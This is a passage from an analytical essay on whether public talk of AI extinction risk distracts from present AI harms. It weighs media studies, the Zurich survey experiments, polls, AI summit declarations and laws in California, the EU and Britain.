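Coverage looks far more alarming in a peer-reviewed 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins. They found that "impending danger" was the most common theme in the first five months of that year, with 248 headlines, or 37 per cent of the total. That isn't the share about extinction, since the theme could presumably include warnings about jobs or fraud. Headlines also tend to be more dramatic than the articles under them, and the period includes the pause letter and most of the excitement over GPT-4.

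In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release for coverage of existential risk. The search returned 423 articles, of which 196 were relevant. The weekly number of articles peaked in May 2023. Most of the 196 mentioned existential risk only in passing.

Horváthová then analysed five articles closely. The Daily Mail's "Could AI destroy humanity?" was the most alarmist, but it also covered job losses, privacy, education and what its author saw as left-wing bias in ChatGPT. The Herald in Scotland briefly mentioned a meeting between the prime minister and AI executives about an "existential threat", then moved on to disinformation and what AI might do for Scottish industry. Horváthová thinks such coverage is shallow because reporters quote an influential person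 on extinction without examining the claim. That's a fair criticism, but extinction also gave these reporters an occasion to write about other things.

The five articles relied heavily on the same few men, especially Sam Altman, Musk and Hinton. Every source was a man from a rich country, and one of the few women mentioned appeared because someone had misused her picture. Only a sceptical essay in the Guardian seriously questioned why people in the industry were issuing warnings. Horváthová chose the five for variety, not at random, so they can't represent all 196. She also says that she is left-wing, opposes the focus on distant outcomes, and began the project because she had noticed so much apocalyptic coverage.

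These studies show that present harms got most of the coverage. None of them measures whether present harms would have got more without the open letters, so critics who say they would have could still be right.

### The argument in premises

Torben Swoboda and six colleagues set out the distraction argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They attribute four alleged effects to talk of existential risk:

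- investment in AI and hype about it increase
- technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while advocating self-regulation
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the paper examines whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Risto Uuk, one of its seven authors, discloses that he works at the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter.

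Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. Their conclusion is convincing. ChatGPT probably attracted investors and frightened the public at the same time. More money could also pay for work on both extinction risk and AI's present harms.

They accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but think this comes from the power and resources executives already had. Older figures that Horváthová cites support this view. In the first eight months of 2018, five years before the open letters, people from industry already made up a third of the sources in British coverage of AI, nearly twice as many as academics and six times as many as people in government. Somebody would have to repeat the count for 2023 to find out whether the letters increased industry's share.

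On the third effect, they find limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, but their counter-evidence is weak. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", but he was responding to a scandal and hadn't chosen the subject. They also cite a complaint by whistleblowers that OpenAI's contracts kept staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, but a company could do that and still talk about extinction in public. Whether companies benefit from such talk is a separate dispute.

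For the fourth effect, they point to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite an executive order by President Biden that dealt with bias and fraud. These are real counterexamples, but two politicians' actions don't show what legislators do in general.

Swoboda and colleagues also argue that the four effects need not lead to distraction, because attention isn't always zero-sum and concern about extinction may even draw attention to other risks. Their evidence for this, and for their claim that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, is a 2023 forum post by Erich Grunewald, so much of their conclusion about attention depends on one author's work. They call some of this evidence "suggestive" and accept that there may be some distraction, though not a significant amount.

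The formal version is also easier to refute than what critics say. A critic doesn't need all four effects, since any one could be enough. The list leaves out the complaint by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors that talk of digital minds shifts blame from companies to machines. It also leaves out the simplest form of distraction, in which a reporter or legislator spends the day on extinction and has no time for anything else.

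### Huw Price's reply to Nature

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to Nature's editorial for a different reason. He replied first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) and then alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The second title is his slogan for the idea that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

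Price thinks that wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction would be so harmful that people who want to dismiss it need an exceptionally strong case, and that Nature's editors didn't have one. Emergency departments and criminal courts also set the burden of proof by which mistake is worse. Doctors examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing one heart attack could be fatal. Courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

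He compares them with the managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. All seven crew members died. NASA's management had said it was aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100.

Price suggests, as a crude upper limit, that a technology that might kill everyone should be no riskier than a commercial flight, which has about a one in 10 million chance of a serious accident. The median estimate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 5 per cent, is 500,000 times that, and even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times that. The comparison is loose because the accident risk is for a single flight, while the other figures cover decades or longer.

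These estimates may be worthless, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Price replies that risk managers always work with contested numbers, and that doing nothing is also a choice. But he concedes that Challenger's engineers had a clearer claim to expertise, since they had designed the part that worried them. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, while Price puts it on people who want to set the risk aside. Both can be right, because a danger may deserve serious study before a government has good enough grounds for restrictions.

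Price has a good answer to anyone who calls discussion of extinction fearmongering, but his slogan is less helpful to an editor who already takes the risk seriously and has to decide how much space to give it. Wrongful arrests have already happened, so the case for covering them doesn't depend on a low bar.

### Harms that could lead to worse ones

Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, especially as they are connected. He quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who point out that decisions about a technology now can severely limit people's choices later. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, TIME, 2023) argues that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The idea was already in the pause letter's footnotes, which cite a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on current AI as a potential "existential risk factor".

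A risk factor need not kill anyone itself. Disinformation, for example, could make it harder for a country to agree that a dangerous system exists and then to do anything about it. If a few companies become powerful enough to resist regulation of hiring software, they could probably resist regulation of something more dangerous. Nature's own example of an AI arms race is also a risk factor, since a race is a present problem that could end in a catastrophic war.

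Some measures would help with both current and future harms. An inspector with the legal right to examine a company's models could look for discrimination and for signs that a model deceives its testers. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter proposing three US policies to address both kinds of harm.

Some sceptics go further and say that fixing ordinary human failings would be enough to prevent catastrophe. They argue that AI can destroy humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious. Since there are already good reasons to guard against those failings, they see no need to put much money into studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people might have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They add that if every technological disaster counts as a human failing,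 the sceptics' claim is true but useless.

Not every present harm is connected to the risk of extinction. Paying artists whose work went into training data would be fair, but it probably wouldn't affect that risk. A wrongful arrest matters whether or not it makes extinction more likely. Remedies can also compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic text from training data. This could reduce present harms, but some people worried about existential risk might consider it ineffective.

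### When attention is a fixed quantity

Over a short enough period, attention is fixed, so giving more to one subject means giving less to another. A newspaper has one lead story a day, and editors who led with the extinction statement couldn't lead with a wrongful arrest that morning. If a parliamentary committee has two hours for AI, any time it spends on extinction is time it can't spend on biased hiring software.

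The total amount of AI coverage can change over months. A newspaper might run four stories about AI a week, all on present harms. If it adds two on extinction but still runs only four in total, coverage of present harms falls by half. If reader interest leads the editor to move a reporter from the mobile-phone beat to AI, the paper can run six and keep all four stories on present harms, but it loses coverage of phones. Critics who say that extinction crowds out AI ethics have to show that the space came from AI ethics and not from another subject.

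Some stories also take far more work than others. A reporter can write up an open letter in an afternoon, but an investigation can take months. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with exposing the Dutch child benefits scandal and problems with COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. A newsroom that ignored every open letter of 2023 might not have saved enough time for one such investigation. It would be worse if editors stopped paying for investigations because the letters were so cheap to cover and so popular, but none of the content analyses looked for that.

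Counting articles also can't show whether readers who worry more about extinction worry less about fraud.

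## The Zurich experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, to test whether extinction headlines make people less concerned about harms such as bias and job losses. They report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that the headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. These results count against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which readers can worry about only one kind of harm from AI.

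### What the participants read and answered

Hoes and Gilardi recruited all their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with the opening text of the story. Others read five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the answers.

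In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later decided this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

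If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate present harms lower than the control group does. Hoes and Gilardi registered this prediction before each experiment, among 69 hypotheses in total. Registering predictions in advance stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit their results. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. With 69 tests, three or four would probably meet that threshold by chance even if the headlines did nothing, so Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted their P values.

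The table shows how the ratings of people who read extinction headlines differed from the control group's.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
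| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 giving a score one point higher while the rest didn't change. So the headlines had a modest effect on opinion about catastrophe. For present harms, six of the seven differences are increases, though only February's is clearly larger than chance would produce. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that concern about present harms didn't fall than that it rose.

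The exception is the May result for impact, a fall of 0.42 points. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but there is no practical difference between 0.051 and 0.049. The larger June experiment found a slight increase on the same question. Its unadjusted P value implies that the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could well be chance.

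Even a fall of 0.2 wouldn't be negligible, since extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by only 0.31 on a scale of the same length. It's also unclear why the May and June results differ. Half of the May participants were British, but none of the June participants were. In May, each person rated one randomly chosen present harm, while in June everyone rated all of them and could compare them. Hoes and Gilardi write in the paper that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes these results better than their title does.

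### Whether people worry more about present harms

In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The questions don't quite measure worry. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, and more capable of causing them, which is unsurprising because it already does. Someone who is certain that AI will make biased decisions in the next ten years, and puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, would give the same pattern of answers even if they were more worried about extinction.

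More oddly, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks and of AI's benefits. Few people can really think that biased software would be as bad as a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps participants gave a high score to anything that sounded important, or took "significant" to mean something other than "bad". Either way, the question seems a poor measure of how serious people think a harm is, and the only sign of distraction came from it, so there is reason to doubt both the fall in May and the reassuring result in June.

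Ratings also let people avoid choosing between risks. A participant can give 9 out of 10 to both extinction and job losses, but a voter who can ask a candidate only one question has to pick. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank outcomes and asked whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. But they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings, and people worried about either kind of harm could sign the petition. A stricter test would give each participant a fixed sum to divide between, say, investigating discrimination by software and research on controlling superintelligence.

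### Five headlines and months of coverage

The participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey. Someone who follows the news may see hundreds of stories about AI in a year. Small effects might add up, or they might fade within a day. The participants had also lived through the coverage of the 2023 open letters. If that coverage had already lowered concern about present harms, it would have done so in the control group too, and an experiment in 2024 could measure only the effect of five more headlines.

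The comparison with people who read nothing also doesn't measure the effect of running an extinction story in place of one about present harms. If the story about present harms would have raised readers' concern by 0.30 points and the extinction story raises it by 0.18, the editor's choice leaves concern 0.12 points lower than it would have been, even though both stories raise it. To measure this difference, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms.

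*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey of a longer exposure, a book talk, with the audience questioned before and after. The survey had no control group and its questions were about existential risk, so it can't show what happened to concern about present harms. The paper notes that little research has examined how audiences revise their views after hearing arguments about existential risk.

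The June Zurich experiment was partly an attempt to replicate the earlier two, but the same researchers ran it with participants from the same website. An independent repeat would be most useful if it lasted several weeks and measured severity better.

The experiments also do not measure what editors, legislators or funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), treats the Zurich result as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects the news agenda, funding or regulation.

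Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton critic of p(doom), responded to the paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't what convinced him. He distinguished the opinions of individuals from the influence of advocacy groups on policy, and thought that distraction hadn't happened in either. For policy, he relied on events in Washington since 2023 rather than on experimental evidence.

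### Whether worry is finite

Psychologists call the idea that one fear displaces another the "finite pool of worry". *Unveiling the global nexus*, a study of the Covid-19 pandemic and climate change, attributes it to Weber, who argued that people have a limited capacity for worry and so avoid dealing with several problems at once. Under the rival idea, "affect generalisation", fear of one danger makes people more fearful of others. If worry is finite, extinction headlines should have lowered concern about present harms in Zurich, but in February 2024 they raised it, as affect generalisation would lead us to expect.

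Much of the evidence comes from the pandemic, when Covid competed with climate change for public concern. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid. The comparison is useful because it covers 14 months of real news, although concern might have risen without the pandemic.

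Other researchers got different results. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites some evidence that during the pandemic people worried less about climate change, discussed it less online and paid less attention to coverage of it. It also cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed overall.

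People's attention might shift even when their level of worry doesn't. Someone who spends all evening reading about Covid has no time left for articles about the climate, but may be just as worried about the climate as before. If the same is true of AI, the Zurich ratings could stay high while people read, share and discuss fewer stories about present harms. Critics who complain about attention would then be right, even though a survey of concern wouldn't detect the change.

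A lower rating wouldn't necessarily show that people had run out of worry, either. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a third possibility, "rational prioritization", in which people compare dangers and deliberately rank some of them lower. Someone who read about extinction and then ranked bias lower in this way would not have forgotten about bias, though critics may dislike that judgement.

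The pandemic research also fits the distraction argument imperfectly. That argument is that a distant threat displaces immediate ones, but in most of these examples an immediate threat displaces a slow or distant one, as when a virus displaces climate change. If worry is finite and mainly shifts toward immediate threats, people who fear losing their jobs to AI should have less worry left for extinction. Extinction and bias are also both dangers of AI, so fear of one may spread to the other more easily than fear of a virus spreads to climate change.

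### Polls before and after September 2026

Polls can cover months of news, but they rarely repeat identically worded questions about both kinds of harm. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is scarce.

Before the September 2026 headlines, YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology in general. It found that 84 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, while 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. *Technology and Its Effects poll results* shows a wider gap when only "very concerned" answers are counted, with 63 per cent for misinformation and 14 per cent for the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi would expect this order, but respondents worried about technology ending humanity might have been thinking of nuclear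 weapons rather than AI.

In mid-September, after warnings from Anthropic researchers had made the news, people still worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 Americans surveyed worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

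The Quinnipiac question comes closest to a forced choice, but it is about who does the harm, not when. Human misuse covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus as well as someone who makes a deepfake, so the 52 per cent probably includes people whose main fear is a catastrophe.

Concern about AI in daily life doesn't seem to have fallen as extinction got more news coverage. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 in September. The September poll had only 1,277 respondents, so the rise could be chance, but a large fall would have been visible.

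Polling over a longer period also offers little evidence that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 to 52 per cent between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that includes both open letters, according to Pew Research Center (2026). It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then. In June 2026, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, describe worry about job losses as still rising. Polls can't rule out that this worry would have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

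Comparing liberals with conservatives may provide a better test, because their concern about extinction changed differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42 per cent of American liberals in 2023 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. If fear of extinction displaces other concerns, liberals should have become less worried about bias and fraud relative to conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives no sign of that, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. But "the risks of AI" includes extinction, so the test would need separate questions about bias and fraud in both years.

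Comparing polls with different wording can make fear of extinction seem to have surged. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In a mid-September Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, a total based on the figures in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Fear may have grown over the summer, but the same person could see a moderate risk of extinction without thinking it likely.

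Jain's poll also found that only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too strong, since people could name only two, but a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI. Only about two in every 27 of those who expected extinction did name it, which made them hardly more likely to do so than voters in general.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of extinction warnings, which haven't led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Some of them are campaigners who want a different message, and they wrote before September 2026, but Jain's figures fit their account. Among voters, issues unrelated to AI may draw more attention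 away from its present harms than extinction does.

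## Summits, laws and grants since 2023

The Zurich experiments don't show whether talk of extinction has affected policy, because governments can neglect a harm that worries the public. At the first international AI summit, in November 2023, governments concentrated on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. The declaration from the fourth, in February 2026, is mostly about access to AI, skills and economic growth, and doesn't contain the words "risk", "bias" or "human rights". This is some evidence that worry about catastrophe wasn't keeping bias and human rights off the agenda, since they should have moved up as that worry faded.

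### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. According to the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but didn't mention extinction. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

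The signatories also called fairness, privacy, human rights and the reduction of bias "critically important". They welcomed work already under way elsewhere on those subjects, but for frontier AI they agreed on their own programme of shared research, safety testing and more summits.

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 civil society organisations told Sunak in an open letter that it was "a missed opportunity". They said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) by Connected by Data, a campaign group that coordinated the letter with Britain's Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories objected to a closed-door event about the remote "existential risks" of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", as quoted by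 UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions.

Damini Satija of Amnesty International criticized Sunak for promoting AI a week earlier as a way to catch benefit fraudsters. In a statement from Amnesty International UK, she said he had completely neglected research showing that such systems discriminate and that officials often misuse them.

The organisers thought existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Three of the summit's four sessions on risk were about catastrophe, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* defends this emphasis by pointing out that climate summits also focus more on global warming than on habitat loss or air pollution. This division of work is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Satija, because the national government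 that was supposed to deal with biased benefit software was promoting it. Later hosts used the same series of summits to discuss jobs and energy too, so the emphasis at Bletchley was Britain's choice.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments broadened the agenda from safety to include innovation and inclusivity. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, leaders called for cooperation to protect human rights and privacy and to narrow digital divides. The ministers wanted to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", according to the copy of their statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of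 Internal Affairs and Communications.

The practical agreements at Seoul were still mainly about frontier models. The UK Government announced a network of AI safety institutes, modelled on the one it had launched at Bletchley. Sixteen companies also promised to define levels of severe risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model, but there was no similar network or promise for hiring software.

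| Summit | Who signed the main text | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | Access, work, sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Access, growth, skills, science |

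The Paris summit came closest to what the critics of Bletchley had wanted. Its signatories dealt with the future of work, AI's environmental impact and the concentration of the market in a few companies. Governments, companies and foundations also started a $400 million fund for AI in the public interest. But the French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

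The United States refused to sign the Paris statement and warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Britain also refused, saying the text was too vague about global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security.

At New Delhi a year later, the United States did sign, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said it would "totally reject global governance of AI". Signing committed it to little, because the commitments in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) are voluntary, and many only take note of other voluntary documents. The signatories treated two present harms as economic tasks, addressing job losses through retraining and AI's use of electricity and natural resources through efficiency. Free Malaysia Today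 describes a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the signatories named none of these in the declaration.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, disagreed that safety had lost out. He said that safety and trust were "at the centre" of the declaration, according to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. In the part on "secure and trusted AI", one of seven, governments endorsed technical solutions, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that "enable innovation", but did not identify what people needed protection from.

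Companies made separate promises at New Delhi, including one to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Good data on job losses would help people worried about present harms, but the companies would be studying the effects of their own products.

Campaigners on both kinds of risk found the result weak. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group known for its work on present harms, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" with an industry-approved agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" but wanted binding laws. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91 endorsements. A text that so many governments could accept,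 including one that rejects global governance, was unlikely to restrict anybody.

An opinion article in Mint, *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, traces the move away from safety through the summits' names. "Safety" was in the title at Bletchley but not at Seoul, and the later hosts chose "Action" and "Impact". The article blames competition between the United States and China, since each can cite the other's progress as a reason not to slow down. The pattern continued in September 2026, when leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies met in New Delhi. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) complains that the leaders listed safety alongside access, innovation and growth, and proposed no limits on frontier AI development.

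Competitiveness therefore seems to have largely replaced catastrophic risk on the agenda. Efforts to address present harms made some progress at Paris and then lost most of it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of dropping catastrophic risk, because the hosts also changed and Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before Paris. Critics could also argue that if governments had spent 2023 negotiating rules on discrimination, those rules would have been harder to drop later. Even so, dropping catastrophic risk was plainly not enough to get bias onto the agenda.

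### What the British institute kept

When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, the government promised that the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

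Ministers kept the harms that police and intelligence agencies deal with, including fraud and child abuse, and dropped bias, which equality regulators deal with. Fraud and child abuse are present harms, so this wasn't simply a choice of the future over the present. Ministers were probably also thinking of the Trump administration, which regarded work on bias as political. Four months later, the administration took "safety" out of the American institute's name too, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

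The British institute continued its research on controlling future AI, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund supported by other governments, companies and philanthropists. So when ministers narrowed the institute's remit, they dropped bias and kept loss of control. This is better evidence for the critics than anything in the summit declarations. But the government talked about security and economic growth when it made the cut, and didn't claim that the risk of extinction left no time for bias.

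### Laws in California and the European Union

California is a useful test because its governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide on bills about both kinds of harm at the same time. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks. He was concerned about burdening the state's AI companies, and argued that the bill ignored smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. The same month he signed laws against deceptive election deepfakes and sexual images made without consent, and laws protecting performers from digital copies of themselves.

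*Examining Popular Arguments* cites these decisions as evidence against the distraction argument. But a federal judge later struck down two of the election laws, so voters got less protection than was signed into law.

A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. But he also signed a law that October on companion chatbots, with protections for children, which is some evidence that catastrophic risk had not crowded out other concerns.

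The cost to business may better explain both vetoes. SB 1047 and SB 7 would each have imposed duties that large industry groups opposed, while SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. California's September 2026 laws on auditing and AI-only firing also make it hard to argue that worry about catastrophe had permanently displaced workers' complaints. A bill that fails one year can return the next, so a single legislative session is a poor test of whether such displacement occurred.

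European lawmakers have delayed the rules that matter most to people worried about biased decisions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for choosing staff or assessing borrowers. Many of those duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to December 2027, and others to August 2028. The amending law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

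The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, as part of a plan to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. It also said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Members of the European Parliament had called for the ban after people used Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Those images had obvious victims, and few politicians wanted to defend the software. Protections for people whom hiring software rejects unfairly are easier to postpone, because those people may never find out that the rejection was unfair.

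Critics can also point to the delay in the AI Act's duties on hiring software. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control, since August 2025, well before the hiring duties begin. But the systemic-risk duties apply to far fewer companies and don't require a separate standard for each kind of product. The Commission attributed the delay to late standards and concerns about competitiveness, neither of which depends on believing that AI could cause extinction.

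Concern about competitiveness has also threatened both kinds of law in the United States. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban could have blocked laws on deepfakes and hiring software as well as laws on catastrophic risk, and campaigners for both kinds of law opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Grunewald's indicators

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald looked for signs that attention to existential risk had reduced attention to present harms. He works in AI governance and considers himself closer to the safety side. His evidence came from policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the history of environmentalism. *Examining Popular Arguments* relies heavily on his results, which cover only the first months after the open letters.

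On policy, Grunewald's main example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. He also listed seven bipartisan bills in Congress, on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. He counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, though weaker than the evidence against it. Introducing a bill takes little effort, however, and Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending both its measures against discrimination and its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

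Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to compare interest in existential risk with interest in 14 topics, people and organisations linked to present harms. Searches for 11 of the 14 were higher after AI extinction risk became news than in the months before. This shows little by itself, because ChatGPT was making people curious about almost everything to do with AI.

He therefore tried to separate the effect of existential risk from the effect of general interest in AI. His unit was the standard deviation, a measure of how much interest in a topic normally varies. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with these changes, after allowing for interest in AI as a whole:

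- Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots": up 0.4
- the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI: up 0.3
- AI ethics: down 0.1
- copyright: down 0.3.

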